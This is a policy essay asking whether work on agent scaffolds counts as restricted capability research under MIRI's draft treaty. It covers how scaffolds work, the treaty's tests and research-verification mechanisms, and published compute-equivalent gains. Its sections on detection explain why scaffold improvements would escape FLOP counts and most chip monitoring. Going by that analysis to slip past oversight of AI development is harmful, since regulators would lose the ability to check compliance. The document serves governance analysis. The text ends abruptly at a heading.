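# Agent scaffolds and tool-use frameworks: capability research or ordinary software engineering?

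## What an agent scaffold does, and why a research ban would have to classify it

An agent scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software around an AI model that gives the model tools, feeds it information and runs it in a loop. In coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the language model writes text, and the scaffold turns some of that text into file edits and commands that run on a computer.

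Scaffolds matter to AI policy because some proposals to halt the development of more powerful AI would restrict research as well as computing power. Anyone writing such a rule has to specify which research it covers. Scaffold work is hard to classify because it looks like ordinary programming and trains no model, yet a better scaffold can let the same model finish tasks it failed before.

### The model alone

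A language model takes in text and produces more text. Software first converts the input into tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model's weights, which are numbers set during training, determine which token is likely to come next. In *How coding agents work*, Willison (2026) gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly continue with "mat". He describes a coding agent as software that extends such a model with hidden instructions and callable tools.

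The model also keeps no memory from one call to the next. As Willison explains, a chat program creates the appearance of a conversation by resending the entire exchange with each new message. So even an ordinary chatbot has some software around its model, though not enough to make it an agent. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), a language model on its own is not an agent because nothing in it keeps a persistent loop of action going.

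### What the scaffold adds

The scaffold first builds the model's input from standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the history so far, and a description of each tool. A tool is a function that the scaffold makes available to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, reproduces the description of Codex's main tool, which runs commands on the user's machine. The description consists of a name, a sentence on what the tool does, and a list of parameters (the command, the folder to run it in, and a time limit).

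A tool call is a request in the model's output to use a tool. It is only text, in a fixed format that names the tool and fills in the parameters. The scaffold extracts the call, runs the operation and puts the result into the model's next input. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

Repeating this many times gives the scaffold other jobs. Models can take in only a limited amount of text per call, so the scaffold has to select what goes in and shorten what no longer fits. It also retries failed operations, checks results, blocks actions the user has not allowed, and stops the loop. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) sorts these jobs into six components: what the model observes, what enters its input, how the loop proceeds, which actions it can take, where the system stores its state, and how the system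 verifies and constrains the work. The paper describes an agent as a pair, the model and the scaffold. An agent framework is a reusable code library for building scaffolds. The paper's example is OpenAI's Agents SDK, which packages tools, loops, logging and handovers between agents so that developers don't each have to write their own.

Writers disagree about where the scaffold ends. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, counts everything except the model as part of it. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) is stricter and requires a running system to have a loop, a tool interface, management of the model's input, and control mechanisms such as limits and verification. A script that sends one question to a model and prints the answer would meet only the broader definition. Some authors also reserve "scaffold" for what engineers assemble before a run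 and "harness" for the program that executes it, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* finds that the two overlap in practice because the software keeps reassembling its instructions and tool lists during the run. A legal rule that covered only the preparation, or only the execution, would therefore cover only part of a single program.

### One failing test, step by step

In an example from Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, the tests for auth.ts, a file in a programmer's code repository, are failing. The programmer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", and the run goes as follows.

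| Step | Performed by | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scaffold | Builds the first input from the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the programmer's request |
| 2 | Model | Writes a tool call for the command tool, with the command `npm test` |
| 3 | Scaffold | Runs the command and adds the output to the input: three failures |
| 4 | Model | Writes two tool calls, to read auth.ts and the file that holds its tests |
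| 5 | Scaffold | Reads both files from disk and adds their contents to the input |
| 6 | Model | Writes a tool call that edits auth.ts, then another that runs `npm test` again |
| 7 | Scaffold | Changes the file, runs the tests and adds the output: all three pass |
| 8 | Model | Writes a sentence reporting the fix, with no tool call |
| 9 | Scaffold | Finds no tool call, ends the loop and returns the sentence with the cost of the run |

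In this example, the model supplies the judgement by choosing to start with the tests, interpreting the three failures and writing the correction. The scaffold contains nothing specific to authentication and would work equally well on a bug in a payroll program. But the model receives the failures only because step 3 adds them to its input. Without that step, it would have to guess at the fault from the request alone and could not tell whether its correction worked. If the tests had failed again at step 7, the scaffold would have added the new failure to the next input and continued the loop.

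Each new input contains all of the previous one, plus the latest tool call and its result. Bolin explains that OpenAI keeps the earlier part identical so that its servers can reuse computation from the previous call. The input still keeps growing, and a long job can run to hundreds of tool calls. Once the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic's software does something similar, but according to its documentation, instructions from early in the conversation may get lost in the summary.

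Small settings matter too. The user can cap the number of turns, where a turn is one round of model output and tool execution. The job above takes four turns, and Anthropic notes that a cap of two would have stopped it before the edit. The user can also forbid a tool, in which case the scaffold returns a refusal as the tool's result and the model typically tries another way. With the weights unchanged, one number in a configuration file separates a repaired program from a broken one. (That is a trivial way to change an agent's success rate, but it is the kind of thing a definition of "capability research" would have to exclude somehow.)

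Model and scaffold are harder to separate than the table suggests, because developers now train models for particular scaffolds. Anthropic publishes standard tool descriptions for a few common operations, such as running commands and editing files, and says it has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs that used exactly those descriptions. It says Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. A developer who swaps a home-made editing tool for the standard one changes only the scaffold, but part of the improvement comes from Anthropic's earlier training.

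### Why limits on computing power lead to limits on research

Proposals for a halt usually begin with computing power because governments can find and count the thousands of expensive, specialised chips needed to train a leading model. The most developed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that nobody yet knows how to build superintelligent AI safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty, which would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Smaller runs would need no approval.

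A FLOP total measures how much computation a developer uses, not how efficiently they use it. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability, and Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which that amount falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train today would take under 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, since 3<sup>4.2</sup> is about 100. A developer could then train it without telling anyone. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, cites estimates that range from three to sixty times a year, and at sixty the same drop would take about fourteen months. These are extrapolations from past trends, and the twentyfold spread between estimates suggests that the rate is hard to measure. Even at the slowest rate, a fixed threshold would become ineffective within a decade.

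This is why the draft also restricts research that would advance AI toward superintelligence or defeat the monitoring, with an exemption for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The draft calls research bans "normally a bad idea" but defends this one as unavoidable, because capping only one of the two inputs lets AI improve through the other. Barnett similarly thinks some restrictions on research would probably be necessary if governments wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months, but he leaves their scope open.

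The case for restricting research rests on the worry that systems below the threshold will become more capable without more training compute, and a better scaffold can have that effect. Programmers who improve a scaffold train nothing, so FLOP totals stay the same and inspectors looking for forbidden training runs would see nothing unusual. The improvement takes effect during inference, the running of a finished model, which the regime that Barnett describes would permit for existing models. Scher and colleagues come close to this point when they list future innovations that make much better use of inference among the dangers to their agreement. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) goes further and holds that for an agent "the capability resides in the scaffolding as much as the model". Ansari takes this as a premise for a survey of monitoring tools and does not measure it, so how much of an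 agent's performance comes from its scaffold is still an open empirical question.

### Two simple answers

One answer is that scaffold work is product engineering, and a research ban should leave it alone. The best short reason is that scaffold work doesn't change the model. The programmer writes a loop, some file handling, a permission prompt and a rule for when to stop. Willison says a simple version takes a few dozen lines of code, though a good one takes much more work. *What is an AI agent harness?*, a guide from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, points out that testing, static analysis (automatic checks of code without running it) and documentation long predate AI and now serve as parts of scaffolds. Covering scaffold work would also make a ban harder to verify. Scher and colleagues expect to be able to verify their research ban partly because so few people, probably thousands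 or tens of thousands, have the skills to advance frontier AI, and far more people than that can write a loop that calls a model.

The opposite answer is that scaffold work is capability research, because what counts for safety is what the whole system can do. Its best support is a mathematical result in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026). The paper represents a reasoning problem as a map of points joined by one-way arrows, where the task is to decide whether any route leads from a start to a goal. The model can only tell whether an arrow joins two given points. The scaffold keeps a list of the points reached so far, calls the model repeatedly to extend the list, and stops when it reaches the goal or runs out of points to check. Together they solve the problem on every map. If a widely believed but unproved conjecture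 in complexity theory holds, a model of fixed depth and reasonable size cannot do this by itself with at most a very short chain of written reasoning.

Gai and colleagues also tried to train the scaffold's benefit into the model. They recorded a model's runs inside a search scaffold, then trained models of the same size and larger on the recordings. The same-size models performed worse than the scaffolded original, and the larger ones matched it. In those experiments, the scaffold substituted for a larger model, and a limit on training compute is supposed to restrict model size.

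The result is limited because the models were small, the scaffolds carried out searches, and longer chains of reasoning, which current models can write, also closed the gap. A spending cap or a permission prompt does not carry out a search, so a ban on "scaffold research" that covered them would be hard to defend on this evidence. Some changes are hard to classify as either capability research or ordinary engineering. Bolin mentions a bug in Codex's early support for external tools: the program listed the tools in an inconsistent order, so OpenAI's servers had to process the same text again instead of reusing earlier computation. Putting the list in a fixed order is very routine programming, but it also makes one of the leading coding agents cheaper to run.

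## The MIRI draft agreement applied to changes in an agent framework

OpenAI's fix for a disordered tool list in Codex is a small change, which makes it a good test case for the MIRI draft. Article VIII of the draft restricts research, Article IX provides for checks on researchers, and Article II defines the terms. Neither Article VIII nor its notes mention scaffolds or agent frameworks, so a developer would have to work out whether such a fix was legal from general wording about training, capabilities and applications. MIRI has published that wording in two versions, and in the longer one the article and its notes differ on what is restricted.

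### Two versions of Article VIII

The longer of the draft agreement's two versions is in the report by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI's *Summary*, an informal digest of the agreement, dates to November 2025. The other is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The website text has no date but is probably the earlier of the two. It requires monitoring for any cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents (an H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip), which is twice the limit in the book, according to a footnote. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) described a draft with a limit of eight, which suggests that the website text came after the talk.

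Both versions of the MIRI draft agreement restrict training methods that work across scattered chips, advances in making AI chips, and the design of better ones. They differ in how they treat algorithms and in who decides what research is restricted.

| | Website text (undated, probably autumn 2025) | Report (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General aim | Prevent research that advances the frontier of AI capabilities or undermines the treaty | Restrict only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification |
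| Clause on algorithms | Improvements to the "methods used to create frontier models" that raise capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment or use | Improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence, or dramatically cut the computation needed to develop it |
| AI paradigms other than machine learning | Restricts all research into them | Restricts research that advances toward ASI |
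| Specific applications | No exemption in this article | Exempt if the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities |
| Council that approves changes to the boundary | 15 states, by majority vote | The United States and China at first, each with a veto |

Both versions define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as an AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

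The Codex fix, which puts the tool list in a fixed order, is outside the ban in If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*. The fix does make an AI system more efficient to use, but the words "deployment, or use" only describe the kind of benefit that counts. The benefit must come from an improvement to the "methods used to create frontier models". If Anyone Builds It's *Article II* defines that phrase to include post-training (further training of a model after its main training run) and to exclude methods that leave a trained model's parameters (its weights) unchanged, "such as prompting". Reordering a list of tools doesn't change the weights. The words about efficiency would still apply to some training work. If a company found a better way to train a small model to imitate a large one, the result would be cheaper to run, and the website text would restrict the research even if the small model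 were no more capable than the large one.

The November report keeps the definition in Article II, including the exclusion of prompting, but its Article VIII replaces the defined phrase with "methods for training general-purpose AI systems". The result for scaffolds is probably the same, since a method that trains nothing is hard to describe as a training method. But the explicit exclusion no longer applies directly to the ban, so a scaffold developer who wanted to rely on it would have to argue by analogy.

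### Three tests in one document

The algorithms clause in the November text classifies work by whether it changes how someone trains a model. This training test is the easiest to apply, because an inspector can usually decide by checking whether any step in the code updates the weights.

In the notes to Article VIII, Scher and colleagues classify work by its effect. They want the ban to cover any work that could raise AI capabilities or reduce the computation needed for training, including better inference algorithms. Such algorithms don't change a model's weights, so the notes restrict work that the clause on algorithms does not mention.

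The notes are commentary by the drafters, and presumably states would sign only the article. But the article leaves some room for the effect test. It opens by restricting research that would materially advance toward ASI, then lists four items that restricted research "includes", one of which is training methods. The opening sentence alone would cover an important enough scaffold improvement if the four items are examples, but not if they are a complete list. MIRI describes the article more broadly, as restricting research that advances general AI capabilities toward superintelligence or undermines verification. The definition of AI in Article II also favours the broader reading. It covers any computational system that performs tasks requiring planning or takes actions in "cyber domains", which fits an agent better than a model that only produces text.

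The exemption for applications adds an application test, based on whether work serves one specific use or raises general ability. Article VIII gives medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation as examples, and a separate paragraph adds drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks. The work must have a specific focus and must not advance general cognitive capabilities, so the exemption also contains a small effect test. The two paragraphs differ slightly, because one exempts work that does not advance general capabilities "toward ASI levels" and the other omits those words. Hospital software that happened to make the underlying agent slightly better at everything would seem to qualify under the paragraph with those words, but perhaps not under the other.

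The effect test is the hardest to apply in advance. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem for training runs. They would prefer to limit training by what the resulting system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use FLOP as a proxy. Article VIII has no such proxy, so whoever applied the notes to a piece of scaffold work would have to judge its effect directly. Developers can measure that effect within days of writing the code by running the same model with and without the change, but a research ban is supposed to apply before the work takes place.

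Related proposals do not settle the matter. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) centres on computing power, as its title indicates, and a cap on training compute would not cover a framework change that involves no training. Barnett would restrict research that increases general-purpose capabilities, which is again a test of the research's effects.

### Four changes to a framework

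Suppose a small software company maintains an agent framework that its customers use to build coding assistants, office tools and customer service agents. The company plans four changes to the framework this year.

| Change | Training test | Effect test | Application test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better file-editing tool | Not restricted | Restricted if the gain is large enough | General, so no exemption |
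| Summariser for long sessions | Not restricted if it prompts an existing model | Restricted if the gain is large enough | General, so no exemption |
| Connector to a hospital database | Not restricted | Not restricted on a sensible reading | Exempt |
| Post-training a model on the framework's logs | Restricted if the training method is new | Restricted if the gain is large enough | No exemption unless the logs and the gain stay within one use |

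The old file-editing tool makes the model write out a whole file to change one line. The new one replaces a short passage that the model specifies, and if it can't find that passage, it returns an error with the closest match. The model writes less, is less likely to delete something by accident, and can correct a failed edit. The change is all string handling, and the weights stay the same. But the agent should finish more jobs, which is an increase in capability if "AI" means the whole system.

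The argument that programming is a specific application, like industrial automation, is weak because a code-editing tool works on any text file, including contracts, plain-text spreadsheets and the training code of other AI models. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before systems can automate AI research, and the tool contributes directly to that ability.

The training test permits the tool, but the other two count against it. The remaining question is how large the gain is, since the article requires a material advance toward ASI. The draft gives no unit for measuring this. One candidate is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement.

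The framework's summariser shortens the history of a long session, as Codex does. A better summariser keeps the details that matter, such as which files the agent has changed and the user's initial instructions, so the agent can work on long jobs without losing track. It also makes each call cheaper, because the input is shorter.

The result of the training test depends on how the company builds the summariser, even though users would see the same feature either way. In the simplest version, the framework sends the old history to the same model with an instruction to summarise it. This is prompting, which is Article II's example of a method outside the definition. If the company instead trains a small model for the job, that is a training run, and a new method for training such models might count as restricted research.

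The summariser is a stronger candidate for restriction under the effect test than the editing tool. It lets a finished model work productively for many more hours, which fits the draft's warning about better use of inference. Barnett similarly writes that running models for longer may raise their capabilities to dangerous levels, which would make it necessary to monitor inference. He adds that if reaching those levels takes a lot of computation, it may only be feasible on large clusters that inspectors already watch.

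The **hospital connector** is a tool that lets the model look up patient records. It includes a description of the tables and a rule that blocks access to records outside the user's ward. The agent gains access only to one hospital's data, which doesn't help it anywhere else. Medical diagnosis is also the first example in the exemption. The connector passes all three tests, unless one reads the notes very literally and counts the model's ability to answer new questions about patients as an increase in capabilities.

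However, the result depends on where the company puts the code. Much of a connector's code has nothing to do with hospitals. It opens a connection, translates the model's request into a query, checks permissions and shortens long results. If the company moves those parts into the framework so that its customers can connect to any database, that code becomes a general improvement and loses the exemption. Good programmers routinely make this change to avoid writing the same code twice. A rule that exempted the specific version and restricted the general one would give companies a reason to keep separate copies of nearly identical code.

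**Post-training on logs.** The framework records what its agents do. The company selects the successful sessions and trains an openly available model on them to improve its use of the framework's tools. This changes the weights, and it is the only one of the four that the training test could clearly restrict. The effect test also restricts it if the model improves enough, and no exemption applies, because the logs come from every kind of customer.

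Article VIII restricts only *improvements to methods* for training, so it does not cover a company that applies a well-known recipe to its own logs. That is a training run, which Article IV regulates by FLOP. The draft counts any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit for this of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the general ban's threshold, because many existing models are already above that threshold and anyone can download the weights of some of them. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the company would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site and could only use techniques from an approved list. Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, it could go ahead without telling anyone.

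That leaves room for a lot of training. A training run uses roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters could learn from about 17 billion tokens before the run reached 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. At an average of 100,000 tokens per session, the company could train on about 170,000 sessions. The draft estimates that 16 H100s, the largest cluster a company may keep outside a monitored facility, would perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week.

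Research on a new method for choosing or generating the training sessions would be restricted if the method raised capabilities significantly, even though the training run itself needed no approval. The definition in Article II counts data curation and data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, and Article VIII has no minimum FLOP threshold.

All three tests therefore permit the hospital connector and restrict a substantially better method for post-training a general model. They give different results for the editing tool and the summariser, which improve a general agent without changing its weights. Framework developers spend most of their time on changes of this kind.

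### Who would decide

Under the November draft, the decision would fall to the Research Controls division of the Coalition Technical Body, the organisation that runs the agreement from day to day. Each state has a representative in the division, which classifies restricted research as either *controlled* or *prohibited*. States must monitor controlled research and make it available for review, and they must prevent prohibited research. The division also interprets the boundaries, answers questions from researchers and companies, and can change the definition of restricted research as conditions change.

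The framework company could therefore ask in advance whether its summariser was legal. If the division came to think that scaffolds were a serious route to more capable AI, it could interpret the existing article broadly, relying on the opening sentence, or it could change the boundary. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body could change the boundary at once, for thirty days. After that, the change would need the approval of the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. Each has a veto, so either country could protect its own software industry by refusing to extend the ban to scaffolds. In the website version, a 15-member council would decide by majority if it failed to reach consensus within 24 hours.

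The classification would have large consequences for open-source frameworks. States may not "assist, encourage, or share" prohibited research, and the draft's examples include funding, hosting, teaching and publishing it. Many framework developers work in public repositories, where every change is published as soon as they make it. If the division classed general scaffold improvements as prohibited, both the programmer and the site hosting the repository would be involved in the violation. If it classed them as controlled, states would still have to track the changes and submit them for review.

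One criticism of this arrangement is that the draft bans a kind of research but leaves a committee to decide what the ban covers. Companies that wanted a narrower ban would constantly press the committee, and if it gave in, the text would offer little basis for objecting. The vagueness also affects people who want to comply. Article IX requires each state to set penalties that deter restricted research, and in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) Scher expects that these could plausibly include prison sentences. He guesses informally that making frontier AI research illegal would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If scaffold developers could not tell whether their work was restricted, the penalties would presumably deter some permitted work too.

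Scher and colleagues drafted it this way because they describe ASI as a moving target and worry that a precise ban, for example one on machine learning only, would encourage researchers to develop something that technically fell outside it. They also want a body that can act quickly when a new technique appears. Their model is the US system for nuclear secrets, in which private researchers can create restricted information by accident and an agency has to make everyday decisions about exactly what is restricted. They also cite older American controls on encryption software as a precedent. The website describes its text as an illustration by people who are "not well-versed in international law".

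These are good reasons to have a committee that can update the rules, but less convincing reasons to leave scaffolds out of the initial text, because coding agents were already in wide use in 2025. A sentence that either included or excluded work on the software around a finished model would have answered most of the company's questions, and the division could still have revised the answer later.

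### Detecting scaffold work

A rule on scaffolds would also need some means of enforcement. In his August 2025 talk, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the weak points of the plan. His June 2026 paper catalogues 28 mechanisms that governments could use to check compliance, but he explicitly calls the question of what they should restrict out of scope. That makes sense for a general survey, but how well a mechanism works depends heavily on where the boundary is drawn, as scaffolds show.

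The agreement controls AI mainly through hardware because, according to MIRI, software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. Much of the plan relies on chips because they are physical objects that come from a few factories. Research needs less hardware than large training runs do. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett, which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable, but adds that researchers often need larger experiments to test whether an idea still works at scale.

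The study covered innovations in building models, and scaffold work should leave an even smaller footprint. Suppose the company tests its editing tool on 500 programming tasks, using a 100-billion-parameter model that processes a million tokens per task. At about two operations per parameter for each token, the test takes around 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. Sixteen H100s at half their rated speed would finish it in about three and a half hours. The company doesn't need to own the chips, since it can pay a model provider for each call, and the provider would see a customer running a coding agent.

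Five of the 28 mechanisms check what monitored chips are doing, and most of them would miss a scaffold change. Reviews of training code and data find nothing if no model is being trained. Automatic classification of workloads by power draw or memory use might distinguish training from inference, but testing a scaffold is ordinary inference. Allowing chips to run only approved models doesn't help either, because the company can improve the scaffold around an approved model.

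The exception is monitoring the content of inference, where a classifier reads the prompts, tool use and outputs. Each call includes the tool descriptions, so the new editing tool would appear there in plain text. Scher points out that users may disguise what they are doing and that, because inference takes relatively few chips, the method gives high confidence only if it covers nearly all relevant clusters. A further problem for scaffolds is that the classifier could detect that the tool had changed but not whether the change was an improvement.

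Post-training on logs is easier to detect. If the company used a monitored cluster, inspectors could check the training code for new methods or look for signs of prohibited data, though Scher thinks the techniques for proving which data went into a model need more research. The company would avoid these checks as well if it trained on 16 H100s in its own office.

Other mechanisms rely on people and documents and don't need detectable chip use. An AI model could review all code at a high-risk organisation and report possible violations. Resident auditors could follow daily work, companies could register research plans in advance, and several employees could sign statements that no restricted research was under way. Whistleblowers and interviews would work the same way for scaffold research as for any other kind. In principle, all of these could detect a new summariser.

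Mechanisms such as code review and registration have two limits here. First, they apply to declared high-risk organisations. Scher names OpenAI and Anthropic as examples, and a small framework company would be outside the system unless the authorities decided that frameworks were a high-risk field. Second, it is hard to separate capability research from ordinary software engineering. Scher's example of a code review finding is that a program implements a novel training algorithm, which an AI reviewer could reasonably recognise from the code. Under an effect test, the reviewer would have to predict whether a new way to edit files makes agents substantially more capable. Scher writes, when discussing the registration of research plans, that predicting the downstream effects of research is inherently hard.

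Under another of the 28, independent evaluators would regularly test AI models, and an unexplained rise in capability would suggest that someone had done restricted research. Whether the tests detected scaffold improvements would depend on the setup. If the evaluators used their own scaffold, the company's improvements would not affect the scores. If they tested the product as customers use it, they could see a gain with no new training behind it, and they would need to run the old and new scaffolds with the same model to find the cause. Scher treats such measurements only as a reason to investigate further.

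For open-source frameworks, inspectors could easily find the work, since anyone can read the code and the discussion around each change. Their only difficulty would be classifying it. Commercial scaffolds are harder to inspect, and the draft seems to treat product companies mostly as a possible cover for other work. In his talk, Scher imagined OpenAI promising to stop frontier training and work only on its products, and suggested placing auditors inside the company to confirm it. In that scenario, the company complies by doing product work. If scaffold improvements counted as restricted research, the auditors would have to inspect the products too.

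### How many people each test would cover

The draft's notes estimate the sizes of the groups that inspectors might have to watch. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. They counted 2,708 named contributors to six major models and rounded up to allow for companies, such as Anthropic and xAI, that don't publish lists of contributors. (Three months earlier, Scher had estimated one or two thousand.) They add that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and an estimated 47 million people worldwide are professional software developers.

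Under the training test, the 5,000 would be the core group to monitor, and the 70,000 conference attendees would be a generous outer limit. A system of interviews and employment checks could plausibly handle either number. The domestic agencies under Article IX would also stay in touch with people in "areas adjacent to restricted research". That group would probably include scaffold teams at AI companies, mostly because those teams work alongside people who train models.

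The effect test covers anyone who can make an agent work better. That takes ordinary programming skill and access to a model, which some share of the 47 million developers have, though nobody seems to know how large a share. If only one developer in a hundred worked on scaffolds, that would still be 470,000 people, more than ninety times the number of technical staff at the top AI companies. In his talk, Scher guessed that a treaty would not need to keep track of all the world's software engineers. That guess is reasonable for a ban on training methods but much less so for a ban on whatever raises capabilities.

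The application test would exempt most of these people, because most programmers who work with AI are building something for a particular purpose. The developers of general frameworks, general tools and the main coding assistants would remain under monitoring. They are a far smaller group, though the draft gives no figure. The authorities would still need a way to check everyone else's claims. If a developer says a summariser is for hospital notes, an inspector would have to read the code to find out whether it works equally well on other text.

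All these counts assume that people do the work. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. That could easily start with scaffold code, because it is ordinary software and a coding agent can already edit the files of the framework it runs on.

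## The 2023 estimate of what scaffolding is worth in training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) studied techniques that improve a model after its main training run, which they call post-training enhancements. They collected published results and converted each improvement into its compute-equivalent gain, the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement.

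Davidson and colleagues sort the techniques into five kinds. Tool enhancements teach a model to use something like a web browser. Prompting enhancements change the text the model receives, for example by adding solved examples. Scaffolding enhancements are programs that organise the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it. Solution choice enhancements generate many answers and pick one. Data enhancements produce better material for fine-tuning, a short further round of training. A coding agent's scaffold can include techniques from the first four kinds, so their scaffolding category covers only part of what such software does.

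### Compute-equivalent gain

An enhancement's compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*. *C* is the compute, in FLOP, used to train a model whose benchmark performance is measured with and without the enhancement. *C′* is the estimated training compute with which a model without the enhancement would reach the improved score.

Finding *C′* exactly would require training a series of models of different sizes. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they usually estimated a lower bound. They looked for a small model with the enhancement that outscored a larger model without it, and divided the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's.

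One of their examples is *Toolformer*, in which Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) taught GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. They had the model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept those whose results made the next words easier to predict. Then they fine-tuned the model on that text.

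GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to train, and GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, took about 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Toolformer outscored GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, so its gain there is at least 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> / 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup>, or about 20. On question answering it beat OPT, a 66-billion-parameter model, so its gain there is at least 7. On translation it gained almost nothing, even though it could call a translation tool. The fine-tuning took roughly 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, about 0.1 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-J.

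The figure of 20 overstates the technique's value because some of the measured gain comes from training a second model, which the division leaves out. In 98.1 per cent of the factual-knowledge cases, Toolformer consulted a question-answering system that is itself a language model, which other researchers had fine-tuned on factual questions.

The scaffolding example involves no training at all. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, wrote a program called LATS that searches through possible courses of action, much as a Go program searches through moves. LATS samples several next actions from the model, runs each one (in programming, by testing the code), and asks the model to score the results. To decide which branch to extend, it computes this value for each branch:

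*V* + *w* √(ln *N*<sub>parent</sub> / *N*)

Here *V* is the branch's average score, *N* is the number of visits to it, *N*<sub>parent</sub> is the number of visits to the point it grew from, and *w* sets how much to explore. The search usually follows the best-scoring branch, but the second term raises the priority of branches it has rarely tried. When an attempt fails, the model writes a note on what went wrong, and LATS adds the note to later attempts.

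On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 inside LATS outscored GPT-4 with a basic prompt. OpenAI has not published either model's training compute, but common estimates are 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-4. By those estimates, LATS improved GPT-3.5's score by as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute would have. Davidson and colleagues estimate that LATS uses 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 times as much inference as a single answer, because it samples five actions at up to eight levels and calls the model twice for each.

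Both numbers are less certain than they look. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a follow-up by Lifland, Becker and Campos for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, reports that the LATS team confirmed a figure of about 168 times the inference. It also lists a score of 86.9 per cent for GPT-3.5 with LATS, and scores of 67, 80, 82 and 87 for GPT-4 alone from four different papers. If the highest GPT-4 score is right, GPT-3.5 with LATS falls just short of it, and the lower bound of 10 is only a rough estimate.

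### What the survey found

Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and several were above 20. These are examples of each kind:

| Kind | Example | Gain | One-time training cost, as a share of the original | Inference cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Chain of thought: the model reasons step by step before answering | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
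| Scaffolding | LATS | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 (168 on the corrected count) |
| Solution choice | A second model rates 100 answers and submits the best | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Data | A model writes coding puzzles, solves them, and trains on the correct solutions | Over 22 on a coding benchmark | About 0.04% | 1 |

Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. That finding is now out of date. According to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, developers once used about 100 times more compute for the main training run than for post-training, but they have scaled up post-training since new techniques arrived around September 2024.

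The main result also mostly concerns training that takes little compute. Only three of the techniques with a measured gain leave the weights unchanged: chain of thought, LATS, and prompting with a few solved examples. The training test would therefore still apply to most of the measured techniques. Davidson and colleagues found too little data to calculate a gain for two other scaffolds, so their evidence on scaffolds in the narrow sense comes from one agent, LATS.

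Davidson and colleagues warn policymakers that many more people can enhance a model than can train one. They put the compute cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, which few organisations can afford. Fine-tuning at 0.01 per cent of that would cost about $5,000, and someone who writes a scaffold pays only for inference. They conclude that a system for tracking large training runs would not detect such enhancements, and that governance should also cover enhancements and deployment. They also want developers to test models with the best available enhancements and to leave a safety buffer for future improvements.

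### A gain of 5 under a compute cap

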